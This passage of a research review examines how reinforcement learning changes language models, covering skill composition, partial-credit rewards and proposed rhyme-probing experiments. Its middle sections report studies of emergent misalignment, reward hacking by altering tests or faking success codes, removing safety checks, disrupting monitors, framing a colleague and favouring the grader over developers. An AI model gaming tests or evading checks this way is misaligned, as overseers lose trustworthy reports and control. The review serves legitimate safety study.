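Training did not always settle on the format that was most common at first. In one small model, 62% of the answers initially followed OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% followed TinyGSM, but training settled on TinyGSM, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial shares were similar and TinyGSM was again more accurate, but training settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and the final accuracy was lower. Neither the initial shares nor the initial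 accuracies explain both outcomes, so something else about the pretrained model, not visible in its outputs, must have influenced the choice. Model size also mattered. With the same pretraining data, the larger model moved to English solutions, although these were initially its least common format.

A stronger KL penalty preserved some answers in the other formats and kept pass@64 stable, with almost no loss in pass@1. But Yue and colleagues found that adding a small KL penalty lowered pass@128, so the penalty doesn't reliably maintain the range of problems a model can solve.

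These models were pretrained on all the formats, so selecting one required no new behaviour. But Zhao and colleagues also pretrained a model on TinyGSM alone, and reward training still improved its accuracy, even though it had no other format to switch to. Its programs also followed TinyGSM's conventions more closely after reward training, including the type of quotation mark.

### Partial credit for rare behaviour

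Clay and colleagues also tested how far partial credit helps when a model rarely or never produces the rewarded behaviour. They trained models to produce one exact sentence, a film quotation about a box of chocolates. The sparse reward was zero unless the output contained the whole quotation, with a deduction for extra words. The dense reward also gave credit for near misses:

r = 1 − D/n

D is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the quotation, and n is the length of the longer of the two.

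They ran a similar test on one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers (x, y) from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117. The dense reward gave partial credit for five steps of the solution, which another language model judged. The table shows how often each model succeeded.

| Model and task | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
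| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, maths problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

Clay and colleagues also changed the starting probabilities directly. Supervised training on the quotation raised Qwen3-8B's rate from zero to 42.8%, and training with the sparse reward then raised it to 100%. Training the models to avoid the quotation lowered their rates to zero, and neither reward brought the quotation back. This is good causal evidence that the starting probability limits what reward training can achieve.

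The result for Qwen3-1.7B is less clear-cut than the paper suggests. It says that training with the sparse reward "failed entirely", but the success rate rose about twentyfold. The dense reward did much better, but the base model already produced the quotation in 0.48% of samples. That rate gives a pass@256 of about 71%, so by the standard of Yue and colleagues, the model could already produce the quotation before training. Qwen3-8B, the only unmodified model that never produced it in 10,000 samples, learned nothing from the dense reward either. Edit distance may be a poor guide when the model starts that far from the target, because most unrelated sentences are about equally distant from it.

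The maths result shows a larger benefit from partial credit, but the reward contained much of the solution. Clay and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same problem, so it could have learned steps that work only there. They report that its solutions combined partial steps in valid ways that differed from their reference solution, which is evidence against simple memorisation of that solution. Even with partial credit, a model trained beforehand to avoid the correct answer, 117, reached an average reward of about 0.6 without ever solving the problem. It may have settled on the wrong answer 118, which counts the pair (0, 0) twice and earned a reward of 0.6.

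### Combining skills the model already has

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that pass@k studies often use problems the base model already solves at large k, which leaves reward training little to add. They built a task that pretraining could not have covered, using 25 functions that change a string of letters and have meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes any letter that repeats the one before it, and another puts « » around each letter. In that order, they turn "aab" into «a»«b», while the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b».

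The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function by supervised fine-tuning. They then trained it using GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and tested it on combinations of functions that had not appeared in the reward training. Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%. If the model could also chain functions, it would solve about 81% of problems with two functions (0.9²), but its accuracy on those problems stayed below 25%, and it was near zero on problems with three or more.

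Reward training on pairs of functions raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four, although the training included neither. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the same pairs added less than one point on three-function problems. Reward training also raised pass@k on these harder problems where the base model's was close to zero, while on easy problems it mainly made correct answers more frequent. Yuan and colleagues argue that averaging over easy and hard problems can hide the new skill.

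The skill carried over to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reward training on string functions alone, a model that already knew the basic Countdown steps scored 35% on problems at the third level of difficulty. This suggests that it learned something general about using the result of one step in the next.

Other experiments also indicate that the training problems must require models to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) rewarded models for separate maths skills and found that they usually failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of maths problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy with this training, compared with 40% with ordinary reward training. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures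 were 78% and 58%. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found a tighter limit. Its models had learned the individual steps of an algebra task, but reward training on chains of three to five steps improved them only if their earlier supervised training had included some chains of two. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues. The results may differ because the training problems differed in difficulty. Yuan and colleagues rewarded chains of two, which their model sometimes solved from the start, whereas a model that can't yet chain two steps will rarely get a reward on chains of three.

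Models that learn to combine skills through reward training still have limits. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a small Qwen model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. It received a reward only when a program passed every test. Its success rate jumped after about 200 steps, and it could then combine effects it had learned separately, such as gravity and rotation. Its success rate stayed near zero on kinds of motion unlike any in training. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could solve problems with more numbers than in training and with new arrangements of the calculation. The models learned calculations that split into two equal halves before they learned long one-sided chains, and some of those chains remained difficult.

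### New behaviour and new features

A new behaviour does not require a new feature. Suppose that 2% of a base model's couplets disparage a film and 1% rhyme, and that the two properties are independent. Only one couplet in 5,000 has both, so 256 samples have a 5% chance of containing one. If training strengthens the two existing features until each property appears in 90% of couplets, 81% will have both. On a pass@k test, this could look like a new ability, although the base model already had both features.

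A base model can also have a high pass@k without having the feature. Under the reward for letter counts divisible by seven, about one sentence in seven succeeds by chance, so a base model that can't count letters still has a pass@30 of about 99%. Neither a high nor a low pass@k therefore shows whether the base model has the feature.

The string-function experiment probably falls between these two cases. Llama's pretraining data surely included nested function calls in ordinary code, so it may already have had features for evaluating them from the inside out. As training progressed, it made fewer errors such as ignoring one of the functions, and 55% of its remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong. Training may have connected an existing procedure to the newly learned functions, or it may have built a new procedure. Yuan and colleagues measured only outputs, which don't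 distinguish these possibilities.

### Rhyme in Japanese rap lyrics

Rhyme in Japanese is an especially useful language test because the written form of a word often doesn't show how it sounds. The word *bigaku* (aesthetics) can be written 美学 or びがく, and many characters have several readings. In *Constructing a Japanese Rap Lyric Generation Model with GRPO*, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) rewarded a model with 3 billion parameters for writing two lines that rhyme. The rhyme score compared the vowels in the last five morae of each line (a mora is a unit of sound, usually a short syllable) and counted the final ones more. A penalty for repeating the same written characters counted as much as the rhyme score, and four smaller terms covered format and length.

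Three listeners of Japanese rap rated lyrics that the model wrote on 100 themes before and after the reward training. They scored each quality from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Average before | Average after | Rated 3 or higher before | Rated 3 or higher after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of rhyme | 2.39 | 2.38 | 23% | 27% |
| Lack of repetition | 2.96 | 3.07 | 47% | 64% |
| Unpredictability | 2.08 | 2.18 | 9% | 22% |

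The rhymes became less repetitive and less predictable, but there is little evidence that they became longer. The number of outputs that broke down into faulty or meaningless text rose from 2 to 17, which held down the averages. One output with corrupted text still scored 0.94 out of 1 for rhyme. The clearest improvement was the drop in repetition, which the reward measured directly from the written characters.

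These ratings can't show whether the model reused features for sound from pretraining. Before the reward training, Ogawa and Kawahara tuned it on about 26,000 artificial pairs of lines with matching final vowels, so any useful features might have come from that tuning. The output format also made the task easier. After each line, the model wrote out the line's pronunciation in Latin letters, so the vowels it had to match were already in the text when it began the second line.

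The model still had to choose Japanese words whose readings ended in those vowels. It could have used a general feature for sound, or associations it had learned from the artificial pairs between particular written endings and letter sequences. Either mechanism could produce the same lyrics, and Ogawa and Kawahara did not examine the model's activations.

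## Does a narrow reward change behaviour beyond the rewarded pattern?

We can learn more about a policy's mechanism from its outputs in contexts that the reward never covered. Suppose a reward for negative film reviews has made GPT-2 disparaging, and we prompt it with "The soup was". If training promoted a list of words, "awful" may become more likely, but "bland", which was not rewarded in film reviews, should not. If training strengthened a general feature for contempt, "bland" should also become more likely, because the feature already promoted that word before training.

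How far the change spreads depends on which weights training altered. In the earlier calculation, an activation h feeds a feature through a weight u. If training raises u from 0 to 0.3, the feature's activation rises by 0.6 wherever h = 2. If the feature favours "bland" over "tasty" with a weight of 1.5, the odds of "bland" rise by a factor of e^0.9, or about 2.5, even though the reward didn't depend on either word. The link from the feature to "bland" must come from the base model, since nothing in the reward would create it.

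By the same calculation, a change can stay narrow if h responds to a narrow range of text. If h responds only to talk of films, the contempt feature rises only there, whereas if h responds to opinions of any kind, the change also reaches restaurant reviews and letters of complaint. Spread to words and topics that earned no reward is therefore evidence of reuse, but a lack of spread is only weak evidence against it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes a similar idea for whole characters. Its hypothesis is that training reinforces the output along with the high-level features that lie between a model's input and the features that select tokens.

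### Rewarding wrong answers

Training on maths problems can improve a model's scores on science questions, which is a mild example of training changing behaviour beyond its target. A much stranger example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model malicious in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on code with security holes, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

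That experiment used supervised fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward could have the same effect. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a "helpful-only" version that had no safety data in its training. Another language model graded the answers and rewarded inaccurate ones, or accurate ones in comparison runs. The runs covered code, health, law and car maintenance.

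To measure whether misalignment spread, the researchers asked the models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Rewarding wrong answers caused significant misalignment in many of the domains. The misalignment increased during training and was stronger in the helpful-only model. In their reasoning, the models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes adopted another character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona", whereas the original o3-mini's reasoning often included reminders that it was ChatGPT.

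Wang and colleagues argue that the spread of malice beyond the trained task is more informative when the model is trained with a reward than with supervised examples. Thousands of written examples might contain traces of malice for the model to copy, but a reward is a single number per answer. If so little information produces general malice, the model probably already had a representation of it. However, reckless medical advice is also inaccurate, so the grader may have rewarded some malicious answers directly, which would weaken the argument.

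The evidence about features comes from other models. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the pretrained GPT-4o. They used it to compare the chat version of GPT-4o with copies that had supervised fine-tuning on wrong advice or insecure code. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions rose most after fine-tuning, steered GPT-4o with each one, and kept the ten that made it misbehave most.

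The strongest of the ten, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get a chatbot to break its rules. Several others concern sarcasm or satire. One is active on scathing reviews and makes words such as "dreadful", "lousy" and "pathetic" more likely. A reward for hostile film reviews might therefore affect more than reviews if it strengthened that feature in a model like GPT-4o, though Wang and colleagues did not try this.

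Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The researchers had selected the features for their effect on GPT-4o, so the first result was partly due to that selection. The suppression is better evidence that the fine-tuned models relied on the direction.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" suggests that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of which make wrong advice more likely, and that training on wrong advice strengthens those characters along with all their other habits. The satire feature fits this explanation well, because steering with it made GPT-4o's answers less accurate. The toxic persona feature fits less well, because steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. It is therefore unclear why training on wrong answers would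 strengthen it.

### Other ways a change could spread

A shared feature is one of at least three possible causes of spread, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Observations that would favour it |
|---|---|
| A general bias in the output, such as more hostile or garbled text everywhere | Harmless training has much the same effect, and the bad answers disappear when researchers exclude incoherent models |
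| Loss of earlier training, such as safety training | Models that never had the earlier training change little, and harmless training also causes the spread |
| A shared feature | The same direction becomes more active after training in different domains, and suppressing it removes the spread |

Wang and colleagues found a clear case of general bias when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people. Within 5 to 10 steps, the model began to give misaligned answers, but it also became incoherent. Correct and incorrect data had similar effects, and the toxic persona feature's activation hardly rose. Among models with less than 5% incoherent answers, misalignment was below 1%. For the reinforcement learning runs, the researchers tested the last checkpoint under the same 5% limit, so incoherence is unlikely to explain those results. A model with a milder tilt toward hostile or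 absurd answers could still have stayed under the limit.

Helpful-only models are the best test of whether the misalignment comes from losing safety training, because they had little of it to lose. The helpful-only o3-mini became more misaligned than the ordinary one, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The two versions differed under reinforcement learning but not under supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the helpful-only model may have given more bad answers to begin with, and a reward can amplify only answers the model already gives.

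Something like the loss or weakening of earlier training does occur in other cases. The helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any fine-tuning, and nearly all of them were of a few specific kinds. Fine-tuning on harmless human data as much as tripled that rate, but the misaligned answers were still mostly of the same kinds. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, however, the model misbehaved across the whole range of questions.

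The strongest evidence for a shared feature is that, among the GPT-4o copies trained on synthetic advice or code, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The rise was already visible when 5% of the training examples were wrong, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Retraining also suggests that the broader misalignment and the habit of writing insecure code are partly separate. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and retrained it for 35 small steps on correct health advice. Misaligned answers fell to 0.5%, but the model still wrote insecure code more often than a copy retrained on secure code. The original training had apparently strengthened a general tendency toward misalignment, which health advice could weaken, and had also taught a habit specific to code.

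When rewarding some behaviours also improves others, the improvement is hard to explain as the loss of earlier training. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved their results on many separate tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated this with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL*. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, improved in domains left out of the training and resisted prompts that told it to play a bad character. Other models improved much less, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room for improvement. The reward covered several traits, so it was broader than a reward for sentiment or rhyme.

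### Learning to cheat on tests

Reward hacking means earning a reward through a flaw in the scoring rule. For example, a model asked to write a working program may instead alter the tests that check it. Wang and colleagues examined a model from the o3-mini family trained with a grader that overlooked such changes. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader almost never did.

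Neither model gave any misaligned answers to the 44 questions. But the cheating model more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that blocked its goal. It was no more likely to invent facts about events after its training data ended. The change therefore spread to some other kinds of dishonesty, but not to open malice. The 44 questions alone would not have revealed this spread.

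Anthropic reported a broader change in behaviour in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers used coding tasks from the company's own training and taught the models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, such as invented articles, that the models trained on before reinforcement learning. Models that then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning also misbehaved on tests unrelated to programming.

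Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Each model earned most of its reward for writing a program that passed the tests and a little for using the right format. Three tricks let a program pass without solving the problem: making every comparison come out as equal, exiting with a success code before the tests ran, and rewriting the test report.

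When the prompt described the tricks and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. When the models knew the tricks only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models didn't. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers for the Olmo models trained on documents, with one training run per row.

| Model | General questions | Questions about AI alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
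|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

Misaligned behaviour spread unevenly. A model that would frame a colleague 65% of the time gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the general questions. If cheating had raised a single feature for malice, we would expect misalignment to rise more evenly across tests, unless some tests are more sensitive to that feature than others.

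Some of the misalignment had causes other than the reward for cheating. Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models in the same way but with the tricks disabled, and the smaller Olmo still became slightly more misaligned. The documents made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had found no such effect in its own models.

Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models memorised the tricks, the coding equivalent of learning the word "awful". With only three tricks to learn, storing each one is simpler than developing a general tendency to exploit tests, and a stored trick has little connection to other behaviour. Some support comes from runs with a KL penalty, in which the models often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then cheated anyway. These models were less misaligned than models that reasoned openly about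 the trick. A reader of the post deleted all the reasoning from one model's answers and found that it still cheated in all 20 samples. But the researchers compared few runs and did not examine activations, so memorisation remains a hypothesis.

### What makes a change spread

If memorised tricks stay narrow, more varied training should favour general strategies. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, and each step that rewards a strategy adds 0.01 to its strength. With one kind of task, a general strategy and a task-specific one both gain 10. With 100 kinds of task and 10 steps on each, the general strategy still gains 10, but each specific one gains only 0.1. Rewarding negativity in many kinds of text, instead of only in film reviews, should therefore strengthen a general feature for contempt more relative to stock phrases about films.

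*Physics of RL* gives a toy model of this for reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what will earn a reward and acts on the answer. It predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for reward-seeking to prevail, and the relation is close to a power law. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) turns such arguments into a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified the framework in experiments with different reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

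*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for reward-seeking in real models. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developer wants whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. The difference in how often they broke it measures how far the model favours what the grader rewards over what the leadership prefers.

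They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. At an early checkpoint, the model broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. In coding tasks with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, the late checkpoints also followed the grader's preferences more on average. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers instead, the results changed comparatively little during training.

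To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They also compared GPT-OSS-120B with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. Training on one kind of misbehaviour did affect a general disposition here, whereas the results for the Olmo models were uneven.

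These results fit the prediction about variety, since pleasing the grader earns reward in almost any environment. They do not test it, because the o3 checkpoints differ in how long they had been trained and the researchers did not vary the range of tasks. The measurements also cover only behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point to evidence from inside a model in Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, where simple classifiers could predict from the activations how easy an environment was to cheat in. That signal grew during training, and steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. The signal could have grown because training strengthened an existing feature or because it built a new one.

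vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the same method to Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no increase in reward-seeking. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in their training data, rewards and much else, so comparing them doesn't show which difference explains the contrasting results.

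## Which experiment would separate the accounts for a linguistic pattern?

Most English rhymes are also spelled alike, such as "light" and "night". But "blue" and "through" rhyme despite their different spellings, and "cough" and "though" end in the same letters without rhyming. An experimenter could reward a policy for writing couplets that rhyme in both sound and spelling, then test it on words where the two differ. This applies the ambiguous-training design to text the policy writes itself. The design below is a proposal, and its predicted results are inferred from each account, not observed.

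The policy would receive the first line of a couplet and write the second. The reward would be 1 if the last words of the two lines rhyme, according to a pronouncing dictionary, and share their last three letters. It would be 0 if neither is true, or if the second line ends with the same word as the first or a homophone of it, such as "knight" for "night".

Some couplets will have only one of the two properties, as when the policy answers "light" with "white". A reward of 0 for these would discourage rhymes with a different spelling and so teach the policy to match letters, while a reward of 1 would teach it to match sounds. The experimenter could instead set their advantage to zero, so that they don't change the weights. Such couplets would also be rare if the first lines ended in words like "trick" or "jump", because few common words rhyme with these but have a different ending. Their share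 of the output at each stage of training would still show which property is becoming more common.

### Where models represent a coming rhyme

Rhyme suits this experiment because researchers already know roughly where to look for it. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent possible rhyme words before it starts the second line of a couplet. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line ending in "habit".

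The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

In most open models, the line break matters less. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme word from activations at the line break in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. The probes worked better in larger models. They used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. For example, when they copied activations from a line ending in "fear" into a run whose line ended in "fright", the model finished with "appear".

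Copying activations at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples from Gemma 3 27B, but almost never in the other models. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout. Their activations at the line break may have contained information that they didn't later use. Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern with steering, which worked at the last word in all 23 of their models but had a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

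*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) provides the best evidence that such features can follow sound. In Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found separate features for a rhyme's vowel and its final consonant, and these features responded to several spellings of the same sound. One couplet rhymed "stayed" with "laid". The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time without intervention. When they suppressed a line's rhyme features and strengthened those of another couplet, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. These models had already been trained to follow instructions, so some of the features may not come from pretraining.

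The Qwen3 models did little to prepare for the rhyme. Lines written under steering suited the new rhyme no better than lines written without it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining gives a model little incentive to prepare, because it always receives the correct preceding text, even after a poor prediction. In reinforcement learning, a policy has to continue from its own badly prepared lines, which may give it more incentive to plan. The proposed experiment could test this by patching at the line break before and after training. If training moved the effect from the last word to the line break, an old feature would be acting in a new place, which counts as reuse.

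### Measuring the base model

The experiment should start from a model that has only been pretrained, because instruction data may contain poems. The pretrained Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters is a reasonable choice. Ma and Rui tested a Gemma 3 of that size and found that patching the last word changed the rhyme in 78% of samples, so there is a mechanism to study.

The experimenter first measures how often the base model's second lines rhyme with the first line, share its last letters, do both or do neither. Some outputs will not be second lines, because a pretrained model may end the poem early or start commenting on it. Training could raise the rhyme rate just by removing such outputs, so the experimenter should also calculate the rate among complete second lines only.

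The next step is to measure how extractable sound and spelling are. One probe would receive the activations for two words and predict whether they rhyme, and a second would predict whether they share their last letters. We can compare the two using description length, the measure from the work on competing cues, this time with the model's weights fixed. The word pairs should include equal numbers that rhyme and share their last letters ("light" and "night"), only rhyme ("blue" and "through"), only share their last letters ("cough" and "though"), and do neither ("light" and "blue"). Otherwise a probe could predict rhyme from spelling.

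Existing measurements suggest that language models represent the sounds of words imperfectly. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) trained probes to distinguish 200 rhyming word pairs, whose last three letters differed, from 200 pairs that don't rhyme. At the best layer, the probes were right 66% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. With random numbers in place of activations, they scored about 50%. Putting slashes between the letters of each word, so that the model processed them separately, raised GPT-2's figure to 79%. Whole-word tokens apparently hide some of the information a model needs to work out how a word sounds.

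A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a probe to identify the sounds in a word from the list of numbers that a small Llama model first uses to represent it. The probe was right for about 96% of words, but the same kind of probe scored 42% on randomly generated lists, which contain no information about sound. The evidence that the model's lists encode sound is therefore the gap between the two scores.

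Hewitt and Liang proposed a more direct check in 2019, called a control task. Researchers needed one because some probes had scored almost as well on random representations as on those of a pretrained model, as Li, Yin and Lin (2023) explain in *Rethinking the Construction of Effective Metrics for Understanding the Mechanisms*. In a control task, the experimenter gives each word a fixed, arbitrary label, then trains the same probe to predict it. For rhyme, the labels could be sham families that put "light", "spoon" and "carpet" together. A probe that scores 95% on real rhymes and 90% on sham ones is mostly memorising, whereas scores of 80% and 52% are good evidence of a feature for sound. Testing the probe on rhyme families it never trained on further guards against memorising.

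### Training and transfer

The experiment would use ten GRPO training runs with the same settings but different random seeds. The seed determines the order of the prompts and which texts the policy samples. Checkpoints should be most frequent at the start, because Du and colleagues saved their first checkpoint too late and missed most of the change in features.

After training, the policy would continue first lines whose last word has both rhymes with a different spelling and look-alikes that don't rhyme.

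| First line ends in | Rhyme with a different spelling | Look-alike that doesn't rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| said | red | paid |
| great | late | treat |
| comb | home | tomb |
| heard | bird | beard |
| though | snow | cough |

A policy that learned to match sounds should write more words from the middle column than the base model does, and one that learned to match letters should write more from the last column. "Blue" is less useful because "glue" matches both its sound and its letters. For such words, the experimenter could fix the second line except for its last word, then check whether training made "through" more likely relative to an unrelated word of similar frequency.

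Another test can show whether the policy learned a general rule by using endings withheld from training, such as "-amp" and "-unch". Memorized pairs like "trick" and "sick" would not help the policy with "lunch". The test cannot show whether the policy uses sound or spelling, because the two agree for these words.

### Patching and ablation

The experimenter would look for a sound feature in the base model before examining the policy. Subtracting the average for one group of words from the average for another gives a direction, as it did for sentiment, but the words must be chosen so that spelling doesn't affect the result. "Through", "shoe", "do" and "tomb" share one vowel sound, and "though", "toe", "go" and "comb" share another. Each ending occurs once with each vowel sound, so the difference between the two averages should mostly reflect sound.

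The next step is to patch only this feature. If a is the activation in the current run, a′ the activation in the run that supplies the new value, and v the feature's direction scaled to length 1, the patched activation is

a + [(a′ − a) · v] v

The dot product measures how much the two runs differ along v, and the patch leaves the rest of a unchanged. If the current run's line ends in "tomb" and the other run's line ends in "comb", the patch changes the vowel but not the letters. A policy that uses the feature should then finish with "home" instead of "room", while the output of a policy that matches letters should not change.

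Ablation then tests whether the gain from training depends on the old feature. Suppose the base model rhymes 30% of the time, or 10% with the feature ablated, and the trained policy rhymes 80% of the time. If ablating the feature lowers the policy's rate to 12%, nearly all of the 50-point gain depended on it. If the rate falls only to 60%, the policy has lost the same 20 points as the base model, so the gain comes from something else. Ablating random directions of similar strength would show how much any ablation reduces rhyming.

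Removing one component at a time could miss the mechanism. McLaughlin and colleagues found three attention heads in the small Llama model that attend to the word to be rhymed. With all three removed, the model no longer produced a rhyme as a single token. It wrote a first letter and then the rest of the word, and the result did not always rhyme. Any one of the three heads was enough to preserve the normal behaviour. The experiment would therefore need to remove candidate features in groups as well as singly.

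### Erasing sound before training

Ablation requires someone to have found the right feature. Concept erasure instead starts from labels and removes whatever in the activations predicts them. The method in *LEACE* (2023) gives every class the same average activation while changing the activations as little as possible. Linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when these averages are equal. Rhyme is a relation between two words, so the labels here would be the vowel and final consonants of each word.

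If the sound is erased at only one layer, later layers could recompute it from the word itself. *LEACE* therefore erases the property at every layer in turn, which it calls concept scrubbing. The proposed experiment would keep the erasers in place during both training and testing.

Erasure can go wrong when sound and spelling are correlated. Suppose one number in the activations, R, is 1 if a word has a certain vowel, and another, S, is 1 if the word has that vowel's usual spelling. If 80% of words with the vowel have the usual spelling and 20% of other words do, the two groups differ on average by 1 in R and 0.6 in S. Erasing this difference leaves only S − 0.6R.

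| Word | Value of S − 0.6R |
|---|---|
| Has the vowel and its usual spelling | 0.4 |
| Has the usual spelling but not the vowel | 1 |
| Has the vowel but not its usual spelling | −0.6 |
| Has neither | 0 |

The average is now 0.2 both for words with the vowel and for words without it, so a linear probe for the vowel finds nothing. But among words with the usual spelling, the two groups still have different values, 0.4 and 1, so information about the sound remains. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general. When two yes-or-no properties are correlated, a single eraser cannot remove one of them both overall and within each value of the other without also destroying the other's linear signal. In chest X-rays, *LEACE*'s method left it possible to detect whether a chest tube was present among patients with the same diagnosis.

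He and colleagues propose equalising the averages within each group. For rhyme, each group would be a spelling, using words like "tomb" and "comb" that share an ending but have different vowels. If half of the words with the vowel and half of the others had the usual spelling, the average difference in the example would be 1 in R and 0 in S, so erasure would leave S unchanged.

Older methods, which train a classifier to predict the property and remove the direction it uses, have a related problem. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that such a classifier can rely partly on correlated features, even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Removing its direction then damages those features too, so a drop in performance after erasure doesn't prove that the model used the property.

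*LEACE* guarantees only that linear classifiers can't recover the erased feature, so it would help to train a new nonlinear classifier after erasure, as *MANCE* (2026) does, to measure what remains. It would also help to check that erasure does little other damage. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) erased syntax from translation models, then confirmed that word-for-word translation, which needs no syntax, became only slightly worse. Similarly, erasure here should barely affect spelling probes or the prediction of ordinary prose. Erasing an irrelevant property, such as part of speech, from another copy of the base model before training would show how much erasure slows training in general.

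Some information about sound will always remain, because the activations still identify the word and a nonlinear layer can learn how each word sounds. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a stronger method. The fewer dimensions of the activations it keeps, the harder a property is to recover, but the less room there is for other information.

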